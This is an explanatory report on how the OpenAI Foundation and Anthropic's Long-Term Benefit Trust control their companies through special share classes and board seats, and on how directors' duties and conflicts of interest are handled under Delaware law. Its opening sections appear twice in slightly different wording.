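# How foundations and trusts control AI companies and handle conflicts of interest

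## Ownership, control and mission in an AI company

Some companies that build advanced AI answer to a foundation or trust as well as to their investors. The foundation or trust chooses most or all of the company's directors, and its founding documents require it to use that power for a public purpose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both work this way, though most of the details differ. The arrangement is older than AI companies. Foundations also control the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk.

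In this report, a company's controlling body is the foundation, trust or small board with such power over it, and its mission is the public purpose stated in its founding documents. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares these statements with Google DeepMind's and finds them very similar. The companies differ in who holds which powers. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation with no foundation or trust above it.

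### Profits, votes and management

In an ordinary company, a share gives its owner economic rights, meaning a claim on profits and on the proceeds if someone buys the company, and a vote in the election of directors. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it explained that shareholders elect directors, can remove and sue them, and often pay them in shares, all of which pushes directors towards the shareholders' financial interest.

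A company can separate the right to elect directors from the right to profits. It can issue a special share that elects directors but has little or no claim on profits, and other shares that earn profits but have no vote. Anthropic has both kinds. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, the trust elects a majority of the board through a share without economic rights, so it would not gain financially if Anthropic doubled in value. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has both the power to choose directors and a large economic stake.

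Anthropic's trustees can choose directors but cannot decide what directors and managers do each day, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. If the trustees disagree, he said, they must go to the effort of removing directors. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

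Suppose an AI company has a new model ready to sell and its sales staff have promised customers a date. In the last round of tests, the safety team finds that in some runs the model gives real help with a kind of cyberattack that earlier models could not manage. The team wants three months to find out whether the result is a fluke and to build safeguards. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes a very similar case, in which the company has also reserved the computing capacity, and suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to model a ninety-day delay before approving any launch.

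According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If Anthropic delayed a model by three months, and that model would have brought in a tenth of such a quarter's sales, the company would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue. If costs stayed the same, that would be nearly all of the quarter's adjusted operating profit.

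Managers make the first decision on whether to release a model. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, or someone designated to act for him, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, as Sharma describes its safety policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" judge whether the risk assessment and release plan are adequate. The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the controlling body can replace directors. Investors with non-voting shares have no say in a decision to delay release, though they bear part of the cost.

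### Legal forms and duties

A fiduciary duty is a director's or trustee's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. Whom they serve depends on the organisation's legal form.

In the United States, a nonprofit foundation is usually a corporation without shareholders. It can earn money and own companies, but it may not pay out its surplus to the people who run it, and it must use its assets for its charitable purpose. Because it has no owners, its directors owe their loyalty to the foundation and its mission.

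In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the founding document directs. They usually hold it for particular people, such as a family's children, who can go to court if the trustees don't follow those directions. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of such beneficiaries. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as a purpose trust under Delaware law and gave it the same purpose as the company. Although none of the shareholders' money is theirs, the trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic responsibly balances its shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

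A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs, as are two much smaller companies, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Gadinis used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how a PBC differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered far more than the Twitter board's advisers thought the company was worth. Gadinis said the directors would therefore have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. A PBC's directors could have had to weigh factors other than price.

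The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Delaware's statute treats a director as having met the duty to balance them if the decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it added a trust because the public benefit corporation form allows directors to consider the public but makes them accountable only to shareholders.

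Directors under the two duties would consider the worrying test differently. A foundation director has to ask what serves the mission, and the lost revenue matters only as far as the money would help the mission. A PBC director has to weigh the $1.7 billion, the interests of people the model might harm, and the company's public benefit. That director could lawfully vote to wait and, in many circumstances, to release the model.

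In practice the gap may be narrower. A director devoted only to the mission can reason that a company that falls behind its rivals will have no influence over how AI turns out, so revenue also serves the mission. Anthropic has argued similarly that its safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success helps pay for them. I think this is the main difficulty with any duty to a mission as broad as "benefit humanity", because a sincere director can use it to defend voting either way.

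## Ownership, control and mission in an AI company

Some companies that build advanced AI answer to a foundation or trust as well as to their investors. The foundation or trust chooses most or all of the company's directors, and its own founding documents require it to use that power for a public purpose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both have this structure, though nearly every detail differs. Foundations have long controlled companies in other industries, including the Danish companies Carlsberg, a brewer, and Novo Nordisk, a drug maker.

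A foundation, trust or small board with such power over a company is its controlling body, and the public purpose stated in the founding documents is the mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared these statements with Google DeepMind's and found them much alike. The companies differ much more in who holds which powers. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation with no foundation or trust above it.

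### Profits, votes and management

In an ordinary company, a share gives its owner both economic rights, meaning a claim on profits and on the proceeds if the company is sold, and a vote in electing directors. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it explained that directors are pushed towards the shareholders' financial interest because shareholders elect them, can remove and sue them, and often pay them in shares.

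A company can separate control from the right to profits. It can issue a special share that elects directors but has little or no claim on profits, and other shares that earn profits but have no vote. Anthropic has both kinds. Under the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, the trust elects a majority of the board through a share without economic rights. The trust would therefore be no richer if Anthropic doubled in value. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has both the power to choose directors and a large economic stake.

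Choosing a company's directors gives a trust less control than running the company would. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that the trustees of Anthropic's trust cannot decide what directors and managers do each day, and that if they disagree they must go to the effort of removing directors. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to step into ordinary commercial decisions.

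Suppose a company has a new model ready to sell, but in the last round of tests the safety team finds that in some runs the model gives real help with a kind of cyberattack that earlier models could not manage. The team wants three months to find out whether the result is a fluke and to build safeguards, but the sales staff have already promised customers a date. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) describes a very similar case, in which the company has also reserved the computing capacity. He suggests that, before approving any launch, boards ask their finance chiefs to model a ninety-day delay.

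Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). If a model that would have brought in a tenth of that revenue were delayed for three months, and costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue, nearly all of the quarter's adjusted operating profit.

Managers make the first decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reported that the chief executive or a stand-in decides this at OpenAI. At Anthropic, as Sharma describes its safety policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" judge whether the risk assessment and release plan are adequate. The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the controlling body can replace directors. Investors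 with non-voting shares bear part of the cost of a delayed release but have no say in it.

### Legal forms and duties

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of a director or trustee to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. Whom they serve depends on the organisation's legal form.

In the United States, a nonprofit foundation is usually a corporation without shareholders. It can earn money and own companies, but it must use its assets for its charitable purpose and may not pay out its surplus to the people who run it. Because it has no owners, its directors owe their loyalty to the foundation and its mission.

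In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the founding document directs. Usually they hold it for particular people, such as a family's children, who can go to court if the trustees don't follow the document. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as a purpose trust under Delaware law and gave it the same purpose as the company. The trustees, who have no claim to the shareholders' money, must use their powers so that Anthropic responsibly balances its shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

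A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs, as are two much smaller companies, the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Gadinis used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how a PBC differs from an ordinary company. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. A PBC's directors might have had to consider more than the price.

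Delaware law does not fix how much weight directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must give each interest. It treats a director as having met the duty to balance them if the decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the PBC form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to the public, and the company created its trust to provide that accountability.

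Directors under the two duties would consider the worrying test differently. A foundation director has to ask what serves the mission, and the lost revenue matters only as far as money helps achieve it. A PBC director has to balance the $1.7 billion, the interests of people the model might harm, and the company's public benefit. That director could lawfully vote to wait or, on many sets of facts, to release the model.

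In practice the gap may be narrower. A director devoted only to the mission can reason that revenue serves it too, because a company that falls behind its rivals will have no influence over how AI turns out. Anthropic has made a similar argument, that its safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success helps pay for them. When the mission is as broad as benefiting humanity, a sincere director can defend a vote for or against pursuing revenue.

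In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a stricter rule for OpenAI's company directors than the ordinary PBC duty. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that on safety and security issues the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". If the board treated the release as a safety question, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the shareholders' loss when responding to the worrying test result, whereas Anthropic's directors may consider it.

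### What the companies want from these structures

Both companies present their structures as protection for the mission, but they describe the threat differently. In the passages of its filing that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic aims to "minimize" the trustees' exposure to its financial performance so that they can judge the balance independently. OpenAI's *Our structure* presents the PBC form as a way for mission and commercial success to "advance together". The delayed release is a case in which the two do not advance together for at least three months.

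Another aim is to keep the ability to slow down or stop. In 2023 Anthropic gave the example of a trust that makes sure leaders evaluate models for catastrophic risks "rather than prioritizing being the first to market". At OpenAI, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release. After reading Anthropic's 2026 filing, Mowshowitz thought the company was now playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. By his figures, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and could afford a delay costing $1.7 billion, though it had also committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing. Commitments on that scale make it harder to let revenue slip for long.

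The companies also promise that the public will share in the surplus. OpenAI expects its foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success, because the foundation owns shares that it can use to fund grants. Anthropic's trust owns nothing that could fund grants, so the company relies on pledges of at least 5% of its stock for a "public benefit" fund and 80% of the founders' wealth, according to Ortutay.

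Anthropic has a plan for when its founders leave, which Jeffrey Dastin and Ross Kerber of Reuters described in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* in October 2026. Once most of the co-founders have gone and their special share with them, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. A foundation controls OpenAI, so control there does not depend on founders staying. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the foundation keeps control for as long as it holds its special shares.

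Lévesque argues that leading AI companies need so much capital that they end up resolving every tension in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, was more cautious, telling Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly.

### Conflicts of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when they must make a decision to serve one purpose but have a stake in another. They can have this conflict while acting in good faith, and may well decide correctly.

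Sitting on both the foundation's board and the company's is enough to create a conflict of interest. Suppose a director votes at the company's meeting to release a model on time. At the foundation's meeting, the same person must then judge, considering only the mission, whether the company made a mistake. Even with no money at stake, few people are good at overruling themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance", and a board that knows the business from inside does have better information. But Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

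A personal financial stake can create a conflict of interest even for someone who has only one job. A director who owns shares in the company loses money if the delay lowers the share price, and an executive whose bonus depends on the quarter's sales loses money if the delay reduces them. Anthropic requires its trustees to be financially disinterested, meaning that they have no stake in the company's value. A pledge to give wealth away weakens this conflict but doesn't remove it. A founder who plans to donate 80% of a fortune still keeps the other 20%, and may want the donated part to be as large as possible.

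Even a board of disinterested people can face a conflict if the controlling body's own wealth depends on the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the foundation's interests in OpenAI at the end of 2025 were worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. It made about $41 million in grants that year. If the delayed release reduced the value of the equity by 1%, the foundation would lose $1.4 billion on paper, more than thirty times what it gave away in 2025. Its directors could honestly regard that as a loss to the mission, since the money would have gone to charity. The stake also gives them a reason for caution, because a disaster with an unsafe model could cost the foundation far more than a late launch.

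Different conflicts of interest need different remedies. When a director serves on the boards of both a foundation and the company it controls, removing them from the company's board ends the dual role, but the foundation still has a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's trust has no such stake, but trustees without one can still owe their seats to people who have one.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

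OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up its for-profit business in 2019. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models and has the same mission. The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attend the company's board meetings only as non-voting observers. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the company's equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

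Anthropic was founded in 2021, and its shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. It is a single PBC with no nonprofit above it. According to Ortutay, the LTBT elects three of the seven board members and general shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, with the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Stokel-Walker counts this seat as the trust's, giving the trust four. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the general vote through a special share, which lets them decide the three shareholder seats. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Neil Buddy Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that the trust will run it after that.

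## Special shares that let a foundation or trust choose the board

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust each hold a share whose voting rights let them choose directors for the company's board. Those directors supervise the managers, so neither the foundation nor the trust itself manages the people who build and release models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes this arrangement at Anthropic, where the trustees can also give advice.

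Suppose that after the worrying test result, the chief executive wants to release the model on schedule and the controlling body wants the three-month delay. The controlling body can try to persuade the directors it has already chosen. If they refuse, it can replace them, and the new directors can either tell the chief executive to wait or dismiss him. But finding willing candidates and calling a meeting takes time, so the controlling body can't do much with its votes if it learns of the problem only a few days before the release.

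Once elected, directors owe their duties to the company, and they may vote against the wishes of those who chose them. The power to remove a director therefore matters at least as much as the power to appoint one.

### OpenAI's Class N shares

A special class of stock, Class N, gives the foundation the power to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group PBC. No other shareholder can appoint a director, however much of the company it owns.

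Class N shares let the foundation choose directors regardless of its economic stake. If votes had followed the stakes of October 2025, the foundation's 26% would have put it slightly behind Microsoft, and it would have needed allies with more than another 24% to win a contested election.

The California memorandum, OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the state's attorney general, ties control to these shares alone, so the foundation could sell its whole economic stake and still appoint the whole board. It would also keep this power if OpenAI raised money by issuing new stock and the foundation's 26% stake shrank to, say, 10%. This suits a charity that may want to sell stock to pay for grants. After selling its whole economic stake, the foundation would be rather like Anthropic's trust, with power over the board and no financial interest in the share price.

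Anthropic also has Class N stock, but with nearly the opposite rights. Its holders have a claim on Anthropic's profits but can't vote for any director. Microsoft bought some of this stock in November 2026.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divided votes and profits among five classes of common stock for its public listing in November 2026. The table is based on the cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, two days before trading began.

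| Class | Main holders | What they vote on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the "Class T directors", a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | All general shareholder matters, including the other directors, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
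| A | Public investors, and the co-founders personally | All general shareholder matters, with one vote per share | Full |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

Class T consists of a single share. The trust held a thousand until September 17, 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). This did not weaken the trust's right to elect directors, because that right belongs to the class as a whole. Class T has no expiry date.

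The trust's control over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, KSL reported, so it does not need an independent committee for nominations and governance. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its control over the board has allowed an executive to take part in board nominations.

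Class F is new. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power until the company prepared to go public, and the change was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic then had to ask its existing shareholders to approve it.

The founders' voting power far exceeds their ownership. In an October 2026 article, Lichtenberg put each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares and equated 846.8 million shares with about 5% of the company. By those figures, the seven founders together owned about a tenth of the company. If they gave away the 80% they have promised, they would own about 2%, but Founder LLC would still have 50.1% of the general vote. A founder can give away up to 98% of their shares and keep a say in how the LLC votes.

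Founders of other technology companies have similar privileges, usually through a class of stock with about ten votes per share. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This is only weak evidence that founder control helps a company, because founders are most able to insist on control when investors already want to own their companies.

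Employees' Class E votes cover specified protections, according to Popular AI, and play no part in ordinary elections of directors. But Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, Class E is more important than the phrase "limited matters" suggests.

Class N stock keeps some very large investors out of the general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives figures from the final prospectus showing that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the listing and the accompanying private sale. The underwriters' extra shares reduced both stakes slightly. The private sale raised $26 billion from Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, all of which received Class N stock. Five of these seven companies already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. With general votes,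 a supplier could back directors who favoured buying more of its products.

Suppliers have rights under their contracts, for instance over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner pointed out that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. Nonvoting stock generally gains voting rights when it changes hands. If Amazon sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would become Class A shares, with one vote each.

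### How the founders' company votes

A majority of the co-founders directs the Class F share, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan. While all seven remain members of the LLC, any four can decide any general shareholder vote. Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes, so he can't direct the LLC alone the way some founders direct their companies.

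If no majority of the founders agrees on a vote, Founder LLC must generally split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. For example, three founders might support a board candidate while three oppose her and one abstains. If Class A holders favour her by 70% to 30%, the LLC's 50.1% of the vote splits into about 35.1% for her and 15.0% against, and she wins with 70% of the total. The Class A holders decide the result, but the founders still have some influence because their personal Class A shares count in that split.

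With seven members voting yes or no, such a deadlock requires an abstention. It becomes more likely after one founder leaves, because six people can split three to three. The rule gives founders who expect to lose the public vote a reason to compromise with the others first. If the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days, Class F lapses and the Class A holders have the whole general vote.

Issuing more Class A stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%, because the Class F share doesn't have a fixed number of votes. If there are *n* Class A votes and the Class F share has *f* votes, the charter requires

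*f* / (*f* + *n*) = 0.501,

which makes *f* about 1.004 times *n*. With 1,000 Class A shares outstanding, Founder LLC has 1,004 votes out of 2,004. If Anthropic issues another 1,000 Class A shares, the LLC has 2,008 votes out of 4,008, still 50.1%. Had its votes stayed at 1,004, its share would have fallen to about 33%.

The new shares dilute the existing Class A holders instead. Someone with 100 of the first 1,000 shares had 5% of the general vote before the company issued the second 1,000 and 2.5% afterward.

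The November offering worked this way on a much larger scale. Investors bought 1,127,000,000 Class A shares at $83 each in a sale that closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). About 1.1 billion of the shares were new, and existing shareholders sold the rest. Founder LLC therefore gained about 1.1 billion votes without buying anything. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". The main exception is a deadlock among the founders.

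### Counting Anthropic's seven seats

Anthropic's board has seven seats. By Zinner's count from the final prospectus, the general vote fills three and the trust fills four. The side with more votes wins each seat in the general vote, so Founder LLC wins all three with 50.1%. The founders therefore choose 43% of the board, and the trust chooses the other 57% in a vote in which nobody else takes part. Popular AI warned readers not to add the two powers together as if they were percentages of the same election.

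The listing moved one seat from investors to the founders. Under the charter Anthropic adopted in September, holders of common stock elected two directors and holders of voting preferred stock, mostly earlier outside investors, elected one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026). The same general vote now decides all three seats, so the founders can fill the third. Public investors bought most of the new stock in November but did not gain a seat they could fill themselves.

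The trust needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control to fill one of its four seats. The trustees can therefore fill three seats alone, the founders can fill another three, and both sides must agree on the last. If the committee refuses every candidate, the trust can only leave the seat empty.

Suppose the board is deciding whether to delay a model's release. The three directors elected by the general vote want to release it, and the trust's directors want to wait. If all four of the trust's seats are filled and its directors agree, the board votes four to three to delay. If the trust's fourth seat is empty, the vote is tied three to three. If a compromise candidate who trusts the managers' judgment holds that seat, he could vote with the other three to release the model, even though the trust formally elected him.

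A tied motion normally fails, so much would depend on whether the motion was to approve the release or to stop it. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei could therefore have broken a three-to-three tie over the release. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, because he would have had a conflict of interest, but that motion would have failed anyway without a fourth vote.

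If the listed company keeps the same rule, a dispute over the last seat favours the founders. They have three directors, including the chief executive, who has the deciding vote on most questions while the seat is empty. The trustees would therefore have a reason to accept a candidate they thought second-best.

### How the trust reached a majority

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, the trustees could not yet choose most of the board. The company planned to increase their share of the seats in stages as time passed and as it raised money, and promised them a majority within four years. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about the company's earlier charters, quotes a clause that measured time from the date the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total. This left the determination to the directors whose successors the trust would later choose.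 The same page quotes a figure of $13.7 billion raised by November 2024.

The trust was slow to fill its board seats. Vox reported in 2023 that the trust would elect a fifth director that autumn. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Anthropic for not disclosing whether it had, or who then sat on the board or the trust. The trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

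In February 2026 a new charter gave the trust the right to elect four of seven directors. The trust filled its fourth seat for the first time on April 14, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The seat was still empty on October 7, when loops urged the trust to fill it.

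The trust therefore held an actual majority for only a few weeks in the spring of 2026, although it had the right to one from February onwards. For at least four months after that, the chief executive could have broken a tie between the two groups of directors. There is no sign that such a tie occurred. The trust lost its working majority through the vacancy, without any shareholder having to challenge its rights, and the trustees had the power to fill the seat. Anthropic's filing describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. This refers to the number of seats, filled or not, so the description stays true when one of the trust's seats is empty.

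Anthropic has also not always let a simple majority of directors decide every matter. Under an earlier charter that loops mentions, certain matters listed in a secret agreement needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. On a board of seven, 61% means five people, so four directors chosen by the trust could not have approved these matters without another director's approval. The September 2026 charter no longer had this rule.

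### One body or two

OpenAI's arrangement makes the foundation clearly responsible for the company's board, including for keeping directors in office if the company neglects the mission. If the foundation wants a model delayed, it can replace every company director who disagrees and choose the replacements without anyone's consent. Managers cannot keep a block of seats against its wishes, and no seat can stay empty because two electing bodies disagree.

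The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on one group of people. The two boards overlap so heavily that foundation directors who used their power to dismiss the company's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. If a handful of people changed their minds, both boards would change position at once. No other body has its own directors on the company's board who could object.

OpenAI's history also shows that complete legal power over a board can give little practical control. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts. Class N did not exist then, but the board already had the formal authority it needed.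 Its problem was that employees could leave and investors could take their money elsewhere, which a stronger right to elect directors would not have prevented.

Anthropic's arrangement partly separates the people who choose most of the directors from the people who run the company. The trustees, who are financially disinterested, choose their own successors. The founders have three board seats and can contribute their knowledge of the technology and the business. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Neither group depends on outside investors for its seats. If the trustees lost interest in safety or became afraid to act on it, there would still be some directors they could not remove.

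Each group can also block some decisions on its own. Under Delaware law, a merger generally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. To take over Anthropic through a merger, a buyer would have to persuade both the board, most of whose members the trust elects, and the founders, who hold a majority of the general vote.

But the founders have their own interests in the board's decisions. Their Class A shares were worth about $139 billion at the offering price, based on Lichtenberg's figure of 240 million shares each, and several of them run the company the board is meant to supervise. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold board seats that their own LLC controls. Four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he would remain a director, with a vote and access to the board's discussions, until the general vote removed him. At OpenAI, the foundation could remove a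 chief executive from the board as soon as its new board had dismissed him from the job.

The trust may also have less freedom than its four seats suggest. In October 2026, neither its trust agreement nor a "Voting Agreement" it was party to was public. Loops guessed from a reference in the charter that the Voting Agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. That would limit the power the whole structure depends on.

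The OpenAI Foundation has much more voting power over its company than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic, but the trustees are more independent of the business. Which design is safer depends on who is most likely to fail. If managers are most likely to play down a danger, a body that can replace the whole board without negotiation can act more easily, provided its members don't share the managers' view. A second group of directors is useful if the controlling body itself is more likely to fail. The founders can serve as that second group only if their judgment differs from the trust's for reasons other than their positions and financial interests.

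The founders' role in electing the board is also temporary, while Class T has no end date. Once Class F lapses, Class A investors will elect three directors and the trust will elect the majority. The case for sharing the board will then depend on the value of representing public shareholders on it, since the arrangement will no longer reserve seats for the founders' knowledge of the company and attachment to its mission.

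## Who sits on the controlling body and how their conflicts are handled

In October 2026, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, so OpenAI has to manage conflicts of interest among people who hold both roles. None of the trustees of Anthropic's trust then sat on Anthropic's board, and Anthropic has looked for trustees with no stake in the company. Both companies rely on methods that boards in every industry use.

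### The standard tools

Suppose an AI company plans to spend $1 billion on chips, and one of its nine directors owns shares in the chip maker.

At the very least, she should disclose the shares to the rest of the board, who can then discount her advice and look harder at the price. Disclosure can reveal conflicts that nobody else would have guessed, but it depends on the person with the most reason to hide them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, said on a 2024 podcast that he had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI has said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

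The director can also recuse herself, which means she leaves the room and doesn't vote. With eight colleagues left to decide, this works well enough, but it doesn't address her influence before the meeting. If she is also the chief executive, people who report to her probably picked the supplier and wrote the papers the other eight are reading.

For a large contract, the board may want formal approval from disinterested directors, who can hire their own advisers, bargain over the price and refuse the deal. But those who have served with the conflicted director for years, and will need her support on other matters, may not bargain very hard.

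A ban on holding stock prevents a financial conflict from arising, so nobody has to notice it before a decision. But a ban on the company's own stock would still let this director own stock in the chip maker, and a stock ban doesn't address conflicts that come from friendship or the hope of a job.

Foundations and trusts can also keep their own board separate from the company's, so that nobody has to review a decision they helped to make. But the foundation's directors then know less about the business, and they may still owe their seats to people who run it.

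Finally, the director can resign. That ends the conflict, but the board loses her knowledge, and if her seat stays empty, a different group of directors may hold the majority.

### Delaware's rules on interested directors

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. In March 2025 the state rewrote section 144 of its corporation law, which covers deals in which a director or officer has a personal interest. Directors and officers are now safe from damages over such a conflict, and a court will not block or undo the deal because of it, if any one of these conditions holds:

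- A majority of the disinterested directors, knowing the material facts, approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.
- Disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

If most of the board has an interest in the deal, approval by directors must go through a committee of at least two people, all of whom the board has found to be disinterested. Before 2025, meeting one of the conditions only prevented a court from voiding the deal because of the conflict alone. Judges could still examine whether the directors had been loyal.

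The amendments also made it harder to challenge a director's independence at a listed company. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026. If the board has determined that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, a court will generally presume that she is disinterested unless the challenger presents "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. Her nomination or election by an interested person is not, on its own, evidence against her. A director elected by Anthropic's founders could therefore approve a deal between Anthropic and one of the founders.

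Section 144 fits the chip contract much better than it fits a decision to delay a model. Under the statute, a director has a material interest only if she stands to gain or lose something that shareholders in general do not. Daniela Amodei, who votes as a director, would lose about $200 million, by Lichtenberg's count of her shares, if a three-month delay lowered the share price by 1% from $83. But every other shareholder would lose in the same proportion, so she could still vote.

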